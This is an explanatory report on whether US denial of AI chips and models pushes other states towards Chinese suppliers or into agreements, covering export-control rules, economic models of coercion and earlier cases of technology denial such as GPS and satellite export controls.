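# Does withholding AI chips and models push states towards Chinese suppliers or into agreements?

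## What is being withheld, and what can a refused state do?

The United States and China supply most of what the rest of the world needs for advanced artificial intelligence. American firms design the most powerful AI chips, and American and Chinese firms develop the leading models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about ninety per cent. Nearly every other country is an outside state, meaning that it hosts neither a leading AI developer nor a leading AI chip designer and so depends on others for models and chips.

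A supplier in that position can practise denial, which means refusing, capping or delaying the supply of a technology to a state or its firms. Governments do this to protect a lead, or to make buyers accept conditions they would otherwise reject. The United States has done it with AI chips since 2022 for both reasons, while also wanting foreigners to buy American. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet for the most ambitious of the chip rules, gave one aim as ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Critics and defenders of denial disagree about whether a government can restrict supply and keep its customers. Critics expect refused states to turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Defenders expect most of them to accept the conditions, because nobody else has enough good chips to sell.

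### Chips, models and why there are so few sellers

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia and the Ascend line of China's Huawei. These chips are hard to design and even harder to manufacture. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer whose factories are far more advanced than any in mainland China. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, cannot buy the machines it would need to catch up, because the United States and its allies control their export. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, judged that SMIC was stuck at the "7nm" generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

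Memory is another bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacks enough of this memory. Nvidia's chief executive expected four to five million chips from his company that year. McGuire was arguing for keeping the controls, so his forecasts call for some caution, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also notes that some experts see this memory as a key chokepoint for China.

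Whether a developer can cut off access to a model depends on how it releases the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells access can cut off a customer within hours. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force such a cut-off, when it ordered Anthropic, a developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines.

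### How a licence works, and why it reaches other people's trade

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before a listed good, software or technology goes to a foreign buyer. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the authority, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. An exporter looks up its product on the Commerce Control List and checks whether it needs a licence for the destination country. It also checks the customer against the Entity List, which names foreign firms that face extra licence requirements. If the exporter needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which chairs a process that includes the Defense and State Departments (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

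Access then depends largely on the standard of review. BIS may presume approval, review case by case, or presume denial, which some lawyers regard as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The standard can change even if the list does not. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Denial is therefore a matter of degree, and a state "with access" may get chips only in small quantities, late, or with conditions attached.

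American law also applies to sales in which no American takes part, such as a Taiwanese server maker's sale to a data centre in Saudi Arabia. The 2018 act covers re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country, by foreigners as well as Americans. A foreign-made product falls under the act if it contains more than a small ("de minimis") share of American content. The foreign direct product rule can also cover products with no American content. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, it is enough that the product derives directly from specified technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment does. Chip factories everywhere use American tools, and chip designers use American software, so the rule can cover almost any advanced chip. BIS expanded it in 2020 to stop foreign factories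 from making chips for Huawei.

Foreign courts have no duty to enforce any of this, but BIS can cut an offender off from American technology or blacklist it. That threat is usually enough to make a company that builds servers around Nvidia chips comply.

For a long time, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country, because BIS did not treat providing computing capacity over a network as an export. BIS had reached that conclusion in a 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

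### The chip rules, October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced AI chips for China and on the machines for making them. McGuire gives the threshold as any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which brought them just under the limit. BIS extended the requirements to Macau in January 2023. Most other states could still buy the full versions.

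The October 2023 rules closed that loophole by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which caught the A800 and H800. They also extended the controls to more goods and to destinations well beyond China from 17 November, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Exporters now needed licences for several dozen countries that US regulations already grouped together over security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Suppliers also needed a licence to sell to a company headquartered in China, even if it was buying in a third country.

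In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the whole world under one three-tier licensing scheme. The United States and 18 partners in intelligence, security and semiconductors were in the top tier and needed no licence. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, under a presumption of denial. Most other countries were in the middle tier. They could receive chips through data centres that BIS had vetted in advance, with a presumption of approval, up to a cumulative cap on computing power that BIS would count by company and by country. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. The administration wanted to stop China from obtaining computing power through third countries, and to reward those willing to meet American security standards.

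Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the deadline for exporters to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, which left governments able to negotiate for access one deal at a time. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS cited the burden on industry and the diplomatic friction with partners whom the rule had relegated to "second-tier" status.

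BIS paired the rescission with a warning that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips, anywhere, risked violating American controls, because in its view Huawei had developed the chips in violation of those controls. The charge had some basis, since by McGuire's account TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Marina Yue Zhang, in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), pointed out that a user would commit no crime under its own country's law but could lose access to American technology. The warning meant that outside states faced drawbacks in choosing the alternative supplier as well as the American one.

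The replacement took another year and a half to arrive, and in the meantime exporters were unsure how much of the older law was still in force. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers still applied after the rescission.

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or only about 760 H200 chips by Nvidia's published figures. Networked sites can count as one data centre. A law firm's analysis,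 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that the control covers changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese customer. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies is exempt.

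The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what BIS calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for the country groups to which the Gulf states were added in 2023. It repeals most of the diffusion rule, though Morrison Foerster point out that it keeps a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. In the rule, BIS warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

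### Five responses

A government restricted by one of these rules has roughly five choices besides going without. The appeal of each depends on the government's outside option, which is the best it can get if it refuses the supplier's conditions.

A refused state can accept supply terms, the conditions a buyer takes on in return for chips or models. Typical terms require the buyer to remove Huawei equipment, screen a data centre's customers, or build to American security standards. The state gets the best hardware but gives up some control over its own infrastructure.

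Hedging means keeping working ties with two rival suppliers to avoid depending on either. A hedging state might run its largest data centre on Nvidia chips and its government cloud on Huawei's Ascend chips, or pay for an American model while keeping a Chinese open-weight one installed in case it loses access. Switching means replacing one bloc's technology with the rival's. Press coverage often confuses the two, since each begins with a Huawei contract. A ministry that buys Huawei servers but keeps buying as much from Nvidia as before is hedging, whereas switching would reduce its American purchases.

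China is attempting indigenisation, which means building a domestic replacement for the foreign technology, but few other states can. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states can train models at the pace of the leaders, in an industry where the cost of the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year. They think it is more realistic for states to control where and how models run, and they recommend combining this with negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models as insurance, and capability pooled with neighbouring states. They do not list switching entirely to a rival supplier as an option.

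Diversion is illegally passing controlled goods through a third country to a barred buyer. An outside state can be either the destination, which cannot buy openly, or the country the goods pass through. In the second case, its government may only have failed to look for diversion, and the November 2026 rule threatens to punish that failure. Renting chips to a Chinese company in Malaysia was generally not diversion before that rule, though US officials disliked it.

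Governments can combine these responses, and often companies rather than governments choose among them. A telecoms operator may hedge while the ministry that regulates it is signing supply terms.

### Buying on conditions is not joining an agreement

An AI agreement is an international commitment to limit or inspect AI development. It restricts what its members do as well as what they buy, so joining one is quite different from accepting conditions on chip purchases. People who want international limits on AI sometimes miss this difference when they argue that states will sign an agreement because they need exported chips.

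If a government promises to keep Chinese customers out of a new data centre in exchange for 50,000 Nvidia chips, it has accepted supply terms. It may still train any model it likes on those chips, and on any others it can find. If it later buys from Huawei instead, the American seller can stop deliveries, but the government has broken no general promise about AI. A limit on training in an AI agreement would apply whatever chips the government used, including Huawei's Ascend chips and home-made ones. An agreement would also normally restrain the supplier, whereas none of the supply terms in the American rules slow down an American developer.

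The diffusion rule came closest to an AI agreement, because its caps would have limited computing power across most of the world, as an agreement might. But one government wrote the caps, exempted itself and its 18 partners, and withdrew them four months later without consulting anyone. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, promised American AI exports "to countries that join America's AI alliance", though for a buyer, joining meant access to American hardware, models and software, which is a customer relationship.

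A club could connect the two. A club is a group of states that gives its members a benefit and withholds it from non-members. In principle, chips could be the benefit and limits on AI the condition of membership. Evidence that states will accept conditions to get chips has some bearing on whether such a club would work, but it does not settle the question, because a state gives up far less by promising to screen customers than by promising to hold back its own AI development.

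### What would show that denial caused anything

Suppose the United States refuses a government Nvidia chips, and a year later that government signs with Huawei. The government might have chosen Huawei even without the refusal. Huawei may have been cheaper, or a Chinese state bank may have offered a loan. Huawei may already have built the country's mobile network and have engineers in the capital. Or the government's industrial policy may have called for a second supplier. To attribute the deal to the refusal, one has to compare it with what the government would have bought if Nvidia chips had been available, given these other factors.

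China was already building a chip industry before the United States restricted AI chips. In 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule, the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030. Congressional Research Service figures show American sales of chipmaking equipment to China rising from $1.4 billion that year to $6.8 billion in 2021. The American controls cannot have started this effort, though they may well have sped it up or changed its direction. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it, so some of Huawei's later sales at home probably owe more to Chinese policy than to American controls.

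A simple comparison of refused and favoured states will exaggerate how far refusal pushes states towards China, because the US government does not refuse states at random. It put close security partners in the top tier, and in 2026 it singled out five countries because it thought chips were reaching China through them. States that do more business with China are more likely to be refused, and they would buy more Chinese equipment even if the US refused them nothing.

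Better comparisons use timing. The Gulf states came under the licence requirement in November 2023, but Malaysia and Indonesia did not until November 2026. If Huawei expanded as much in Malaysia and Indonesia as in the Gulf during those three years, denial is a poor explanation for its growth. Another test is whether states return to Nvidia when they regain access. A state that turned to Huawei because it could not get Nvidia chips should turn back, at least partly, once it can. The diffusion rule would have made a good test because it drew a sharp line between 18 partners and the states ranked below them, but nobody enforced it, so at most it can show how states reacted to a threat. The November 2026 rule is too recent to have changed many orders.

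A chip shortage can also look like an export denial. McGuire wrote in late 2025 that Nvidia could barely meet American demand alone, so a foreign buyer still waiting for chips may already have a licence but be far back in the queue.

A state's threat to turn to Chinese suppliers is weak evidence that it would do so. A minister who says his country will go to Huawei if Washington refuses is bargaining, and would say the same whether or not he meant it. Nvidia has its own reason to repeat the claim, because it wants to sell chips. Contracts are better evidence than statements, and chips installed and running are better still. Apparent successes of denial should be judged just as strictly. A government that removes Huawei equipment and receives American chips may have wanted the American security relationship all along, and the chips may not have affected its decision.

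## When does a threat to withhold supply win compliance, and when does it drive states away?

A state that depends on a foreign supplier will accept that supplier's conditions if doing so leaves it better off than losing the supply would. Economists call this a participation condition. It is nearly a truism, but applying it requires specifying what the state would lose by refusing, and much of the argument about chip denial is about the size of that loss.

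Write V_in for what the state gets with full access to the supply, V_out for its outside option, and T for what it costs the state to do as the supplier asks. The state complies if

V_in − T ≥ V_out

The most the supplier can ask for is therefore V_in − V_out, and this gap is its power over the state. The supplier can widen the gap by making its own product better or cheaper, which raises V_in, or by making the alternatives worse, which lowers V_out. The American warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips lowers V_out by making Huawei a more dangerous choice.

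The condition only applies if the supplier offers a way to comply. When the United States refuses a buyer outright to protect its lead, the buyer has no terms to accept and a strong reason to improve its alternatives. A flat refusal should therefore push a state towards other suppliers more strongly than an offer with harsh terms does.

In *Comment*, a response to recent economic work on the subject, the political scientist Jeffry Frieden (2026) agrees that a threat works as long as the target is better off complying than resisting, but he doubts that outsiders can know what a government wants. He adds that a threat has to affect whoever is blocking the concession. If a country's army opposes the concession, sanctions that hurt only exporters may achieve nothing. The same could be true of chips, since a threat to a country's data-centre companies may not move a government whose main telecoms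 operator runs on Huawei equipment and does not need Nvidia's.

### Why states prepare before the threat arrives

So far we have treated V_out as fixed, but a state can raise it in advance by building an alternative or finding a second supplier. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what happens when every state anticipates the threat and prepares for it.

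The basic model has one dominant supplier, a "hegemon" that represents the United States, and many identical foreign countries. The product is financial services, such as payment systems. Banks in each foreign country can use the American service, a domestic one, or a mix of the two. Both services improve as more banks use them, but the American service benefits from use anywhere in the world, while the domestic one benefits only from use at home.

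Events then happen in a fixed order:

1. Each foreign government sets taxes and subsidies on its own banks' use of the two services. It cannot change them later.
2. The supplier makes every foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The bank must make a payment and use the two services in the proportions the supplier wants, or lose access to the American service.
3. The banks accept or refuse, and production takes place.

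In this model, the supplier raises its demand until the bank is only just willing to accept, so the supplier takes all of V_in − V_out. The foreign country keeps only V_out, however valuable the American service is. Its government foresees this and therefore cares only about V_out. Each payment sent through the American system lowers V_out, because the home system works less well when it handles fewer payments. The government's best policy is therefore to subsidise the home service and keep its banks off the American one entirely. Every country reasons the same way, so the supplier ends up with no power because no country depends on it.

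Suppose, for illustration, that a country gets 100 from the American service, 60 if it loses access without having prepared, and 70 if it builds its own system from the start. If the country is unprepared, the supplier can demand 40 and leave it with 60. The country expects this, so it builds its own system and gets 70. Total value falls from 100 to 70, and the supplier gains nothing from its ability to coerce.

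A global payment system is efficient because everyone uses it, and these economies of scale make a system that serves only one country a poor substitute. A country that has relied on the global system for years therefore has a very low V_out, and the supplier has an incentive to keep it low. In the model, the supplier pushes foreign banks to use their home alternative less than would be efficient. American demands that buyers remove Huawei equipment have a similar effect, whatever their security purpose. Complying burdens the buyer now and leaves it easier to threaten later.

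When countries leave the global system, it becomes less useful to those that remain, which can lead them to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". They show that every foreign country ends up worse off than if nobody had been able to coerce it, even though each chose a sensible policy given what the others were doing.

The paper describes full decoupling as a stark result. In its general model, which has many sectors and prices that respond to policy, states move away from the supplier but need not leave it. If a country's policies can affect neither prices nor the productivity of the alternative, its best policy is to do nothing and let its firms choose. Most outside states seem to be close to this position with AI chips. Even if the Malaysian government put a Malaysian chip in every local data centre, it would not create enough demand to make the chip competitive.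 China is large enough for its own purchases to improve Huawei's products. The model therefore implies that China has a strong reason to develop its own chips and that most other states have a reason to look for a second foreign supplier, although the basic model does not include that option.

### What a supplier gains by limiting itself

In the earlier example, the country gets 100 with access, 60 without, and 70 if it builds its own system. If the supplier could promise never to take more than 20, the country would keep 80 by relying on it. That is more than the 70 it would get by building, so it would not build, and the supplier would get 20 instead of nothing.

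Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this for their basic model. If the supplier commits to taking a small enough fraction of what access is worth, both it and the foreign countries do better than when it can demand anything. Foreign governments still discourage use of its service a little, but the supplier finds it worthwhile to offset this, and countries end up using the service as much as they would if nobody could coerce them. They suggest that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization have served the United States in this way. Frieden similarly describes the postwar order as a set of institutions that assured other countries that the United States would not unduly exploit its position.

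The supplier will later want to break the promise. Once the country has decided not to build its own system, the supplier can take 40 as easily as 20. The promise changes the country's decision only if something will hold the supplier to it, and it is hard to see what would do that for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security can rewrite its licence conditions, and the AI Diffusion Rule lasted only four months. A government that signs supply terms today has to guess what the terms will be when its chips need replacing. Long contracts with Nvidia do not help much, since Nvidia cannot deliver chips if the US government forbids the sale.

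For American policy, this means the harshness of any one demand may matter less than how buyers expect the supplier to behave in future. A state might accept a fairly demanding condition from a predictable supplier but start looking for alternatives to an unpredictable one that currently asks for very little.

### How much power comes with a 95 per cent share

Clayton and colleagues also propose a way to measure a supplier's power over a country. It is the proportional loss of profit that the country's firms would suffer if the supplier cut them off, after they had rearranged their purchases as well as they could:

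Power = log V_in − log V_out

Economists can estimate this from trade data. It depends on how much buyers spend on each kind of input, how much of that they import, what share of the imports the supplier controls, and how easily buyers can replace one source with another. Economists measure this ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 5, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of one source leads buyers to cut their relative purchases from it by about 5 per cent.

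The core of the measure is the rise in the cost of a bundle of imported inputs when the supplier withdraws its part. If the supplier has a share s of the spending on that bundle, and the elasticity between foreign sources is e, then losing the supplier multiplies the cost of the bundle by

(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

The following values are illustrations of the formula and not estimates for AI chips.

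| Supplier's share of spending | Cost multiplied by (e = 2) | Cost multiplied by (e = 5) | Cost multiplied by (e = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 3.16 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.11 | 1.40 |
| 85% | 6.67 | 1.61 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.19 | 1.08 |

If the elasticity is 5 and the supplier's demand would hurt the buyer as much as an 80 per cent rise in the cost of its chips, the buyer accepts only when the supplier has more than about 90.5 per cent of the market. Refusing would raise the buyer's chip costs by 111 per cent if the supplier's share were 95 per cent, but by only 61 per cent if it were 85 per cent. A rival with a tenth of the market is therefore enough to defeat this demand, even though the supplier would still look dominant by market share.

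A supplier's power falls fastest when its share is close to 100 per cent. With the same elasticity, a drop in share from 95 to 85 per cent cuts the cost of refusing by about 51 percentage points, whereas a drop from 60 to 50 per cent cuts it by about 7.

The supplier's power depends on the bundle's share of the buyer's budget as well as on its cost. In the simplest version, for a buyer that imports all its chips, power equals the share of its spending that goes on chips, times the logarithm of the factor in the table, times 4. (The 4 comes from the assumed returns to scale.) By this calculation, a data-centre company that spends half its budget on chips from a supplier with 95 per cent of the market would lose about 78 per cent of its profits if the supplier cut it off. In an economy where chips are 1 per cent of firms' spending, firms would lose about 3 per cent. These figures are again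 illustrative, but the contrast is probably real. A company that rents out computing power may have to accept almost any demand, while its government could more easily hold out.

The paper's estimates use 2019 data and cover whole economies. They show that American power over other countries relies heavily on finance, where the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 per cent of what a country imports. Chinese power comes almost entirely from goods. The main estimates group all goods and non-financial services together, so they give no separate figure for chips. They do show the importance of the American coalition, which in the study includes Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the euro area. The United States also needs these partners to control the supply of advanced chips.

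An alternative supplier also takes more power from the dominant supplier than it gains itself. Clayton and colleagues argue that if China provided 10 per cent of the world's financial services, a small or medium-sized country could withstand much of the pressure from the American side without becoming exposed to Chinese pressure. The same reasoning favours hedging over switching for chips. A government that moved all its computing to Huawei would exchange one dominant supplier for another. If it kept 90 per cent with Nvidia and 10 per cent with Huawei, it would still have most of the better hardware and would be much harder to threaten, provided Huawei could expand deliveries when needed.

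### Chokepoints and the slow way out

A large market share does not by itself let a government cut anyone off. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines what else it takes, starting from how global networks grow. They tend to form around a few hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them.

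A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. It needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions capable of giving the orders. The United States and its European allies together could do both with SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks exchange payment messages. The United States could watch a great deal of internet traffic because it passed through American companies, but no US agency had the power to make those companies cut other countries off.

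In chips, the foreign direct product rule and the American licensing system meet both requirements. The US government also learns from licence applications who is building what. A model that runs on its developer's servers puts the developer's government in a similar position, but open-weight models have no hub to control. In this they resemble the oil market, which Farrell and Newman cite as having too many sellers for any single point of control.

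Farrell and Newman expect hubs to be hard to escape in the short and medium term, because a challenger needs both a good product and many users willing to switch at about the same time. But states stay only while the benefits exceed the costs, and the more a government uses its hubs against others, the more they will look for a way out. In 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, and Farrell and Newman write that this appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. China already had a policy of reducing that reliance, so the ban, like the later chip controls, can at most have strengthened it.

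They think the greater danger for the United States comes from its allies, which control some of the hubs or could build their own. This concern applies fairly strongly to chips, because neither Huawei nor the United States can easily replace TSMC or the European and Japanese makers of chipmaking machines. The US power to deny chips therefore depends on Taiwan, Japan and European countries continuing to cooperate.

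The two accounts differ on timing. In Clayton and colleagues' model, states prepare before anyone threatens them, while Farrell and Newman describe states that mostly find themselves locked in and start leaving after the threats have begun. The second account seems more realistic for AI chips, since few governments had thought about their dependence on Nvidia before 2022. If so, several years of compliance would be weak evidence that withholding supply is safe for the supplier, because states would also comply while they were still building alternatives.

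### Why penalties recruit members to a climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus reaches a much more hopeful result about threats. He asked how to get countries into a climate agreement when each would rather let the others cut emissions. A country that cuts emissions pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world. In his proposed club, members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

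He tested this with a model of 15 regions, using carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. For each combination he looked for a stable membership, meaning one in which no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together. With no tariff, no region joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 per cent or more brought in all or nearly all of them. At $50, the tariff had to be about 5 per cent.

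In his calculation for the United States, most of the incentive that tariffs create comes from charging them to outsiders rather than from avoiding them. He assumes a carbon price of $25 and a club that already contains the other high-income countries. Without tariffs, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Of this $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from not facing the tariff and $36.7 billion from charging it, as a member, to countries that are still outside.

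The club failed at a carbon price of $100. Nordhaus explains that the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm a tariff does to a non-member stays the same. At $100, most regions preferred paying the tariff to complying, so the participation condition was not met. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target, because so few regions took part.

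Nordhaus presents his results as an extended example and warns that such tariffs could damage the trading system. He assumes that countries would first change international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals does offer a precedent for penalties on outsiders, since it restricted trade with non-members.

### What decides between joining and leaving

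The two models have more in common than their results suggest, since in both a state compares what it would lose by complying with what it would lose by refusing. Three assumptions account for most of the difference.

Nordhaus's model has only one club, so a non-member cannot join a competing group with laxer rules, and non-members do not retaliate. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a state can build its own substitute. Neither model includes a second great power offering to replace what the first withholds, but outside states hope Huawei will provide such a replacement. In a separate paper on two rival hegemons, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that a hegemon will try to contain its rival when the two sell close substitutes, because a stronger rival would give the targeted countries a better alternative. This suggests that the United States will try harder to keep Huawei's chips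 off foreign markets as they improve.

The size of the demand differs as well. Members of Nordhaus's club must all adopt the same fixed carbon price, and the club recruits well only while that price is moderate. The supplier in the coercion model takes everything it can, so a state gains nothing by staying. American supply terms have usually fallen between these two. Screening a data centre's customers is a small burden for a government compared with the benefit of the chips it gets, but removing Huawei from a national phone network could be a large one.

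Compliance also depends on whether states trust that supply will continue. A country that joins Nordhaus's club and charges the agreed carbon price knows it will escape the tariff, because the rules are fixed before anyone decides. In the coercion model, the supplier makes its demand after other states have chosen their policies, and nothing stops it from asking for more than they hoped. When Clayton and colleagues let the supplier commit to a limit on its demands, states use its services again. The climate club may therefore attract members as much through its fixed rules as through its tariffs.

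Members of Nordhaus's club profit from punishing outsiders, because moderate tariffs benefit the countries that charge them. A government that withholds chips costs its own companies sales, so Nordhaus is a poor guide to chip denial in this respect too. During a shortage the cost hardly matters, since Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else, and the threat is therefore credible. If supply caught up with demand, the threat would become more expensive to carry out and less credible.

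### How far the models fit AI

Clayton and colleagues built their basic model to explain financial services such as payment systems, which are worth little unless others use them. An AI chip is useful to its owner even if nobody else uses the same kind, although a widely used chip attracts more software and more engineers who know how to program it. The pull towards one global supplier is therefore probably weaker for chips, and so is the doom loop.

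A data centre cut off from Nvidia also keeps the chips it has already installed, whereas a bank cut off from a payment network loses the service at once. The threat concerns replacements and the next generation of chips, which gives the state some years to find another supplier. Access to a model on an American company's servers is much more like access to a payment network, because it can end the same day. If the coercion model applies to AI at all, it should apply best to hosted models. But governments can also prepare an alternative to hosted models more easily, by downloading an open-weight model in advance.

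A supplier's threat is stronger when its rivals can produce only a limited amount. The cost formula assumes that a refused buyer can purchase as much as it likes from the remaining sellers without pushing up prices. That assumption is reasonable for one small country, but it would fail if the United States refused many countries at once and they all turned to Huawei, which has struggled to finish enough chips for China. The formula would then understate American power, perhaps by a lot.

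Spending shares may also mislead, because a government that expects AI to determine its future growth or military strength will value access far above what it currently spends on chips. That makes it more willing to accept conditions, but also more willing to pay for an inferior alternative that nobody can switch off. We can't tell from the models which effect is larger.

The main calculations also concern private firms that are each too small to affect the market by refusing. Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates can bargain as a state and offer money, energy and military cooperation in return for chips. An appendix by Clayton and colleagues extends the model to pressure on governments, with demands such as a vote at the United Nations or diplomatic recognition of another country. Even there, the supplier makes a single offer, which the government accepts or rejects. Real governments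 make counter-offers, and they can sign an agreement but carry out only part of it.

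## What did earlier technology denials do?

Some earlier decisions to withhold technology are old enough for their effects to be visible. The five cases here concern satellite navigation, commercial satellites, armed drones, nuclear fuel and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In most of them, other states found or built an alternative, as the economic models predict, but they rarely stopped dealing with the original supplier. The ozone treaty is the clearest case in which withholding trade helped bring outsiders into an agreement, and its richer members also paid the poorer ones to take part.

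### Satellite navigation

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and lets anyone use it for free. Until May 2000, it added deliberate errors to the public signal, which could put a position out by about 100 metres, and kept an accurate signal for itself and its allies. President Clinton then ended the practice, but the United States could still jam the public signal over a war zone, so other states now had to worry mainly about being denied the signal in the future.

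Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems despite better access to GPS. China launched its first BeiDou test satellite in 2000 (Hoffner, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, 2020) and completed a worldwide network in 2020. The European Union approved its Galileo system in 2002, launched a first test satellite in 2005 and opened the service in 2016, after spending roughly ten billion euros. China's reason is fairly obvious, since no army wants its missiles to depend on a signal its likely opponent controls. European governments had less to fear from Washington, but they also wanted the jobs and the technology.

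Neither system replaced GPS. An ordinary phone now uses all three signals together, so its user gains a backup without giving anything up. AI chips are harder to combine because Nvidia's and Huawei's each need their own software, and a data centre that wants both has to pay to support two sets.

### Commercial satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

In March 1999 the United States returned commercial satellites and their parts to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's licensing rules for arms exports, which had covered commercial satellites for most of the time since 1976. Satellites had moved to the Commerce Department's milder rules in 1996, but Congress reversed this after American companies allegedly helped a Chinese rocket maker work out why two of its launches had failed. Satellites and their parts stayed under ITAR until 2014. In practice this closed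 the Chinese market to American satellites and stopped other countries from launching satellites with American parts on Chinese rockets. Buyers elsewhere could still order American satellites but had to wait for licences.

The French company Alcatel Space responded in 2002 by advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no controlled American parts. The first one flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite components, also reduced its dependence on American parts because of "unacceptable" delays in getting licences, according to a company representative quoted in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008).

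American satellite makers lost a lot of business in these years, and the industry blamed the rule. Their share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, according to Hoffner. Estimates of the lost revenue vary widely. The Space Review put it between $2.5 billion and $6 billion since 1999, counting sales to China and a few contracts elsewhere. Breaking Defense cites $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, a figure from the companies' own trade association. A US government survey that Hoffner describes found $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about 1 per cent of the American space industry's revenue.

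Hoffner thinks critics blame the rule too much. The American share had recovered to 69 per cent by 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR. American companies had also dominated the market during some earlier years under ITAR. The fall after 1999 coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. Iridium had launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, so the critics' baseline years were unusually good.

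The early figures are also hard to use because the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports a study that blamed export controls for a 30-point fall in the American share in 2000 alone. If that study counted launches, most of those satellites were ordered before the 1999 change. Alcatel's share had doubled to over 20 per cent by 2004, according to The Space Review, but no ITAR-free satellite had flown by then. Via Satellite (2000) acknowledged that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline came from the controls.

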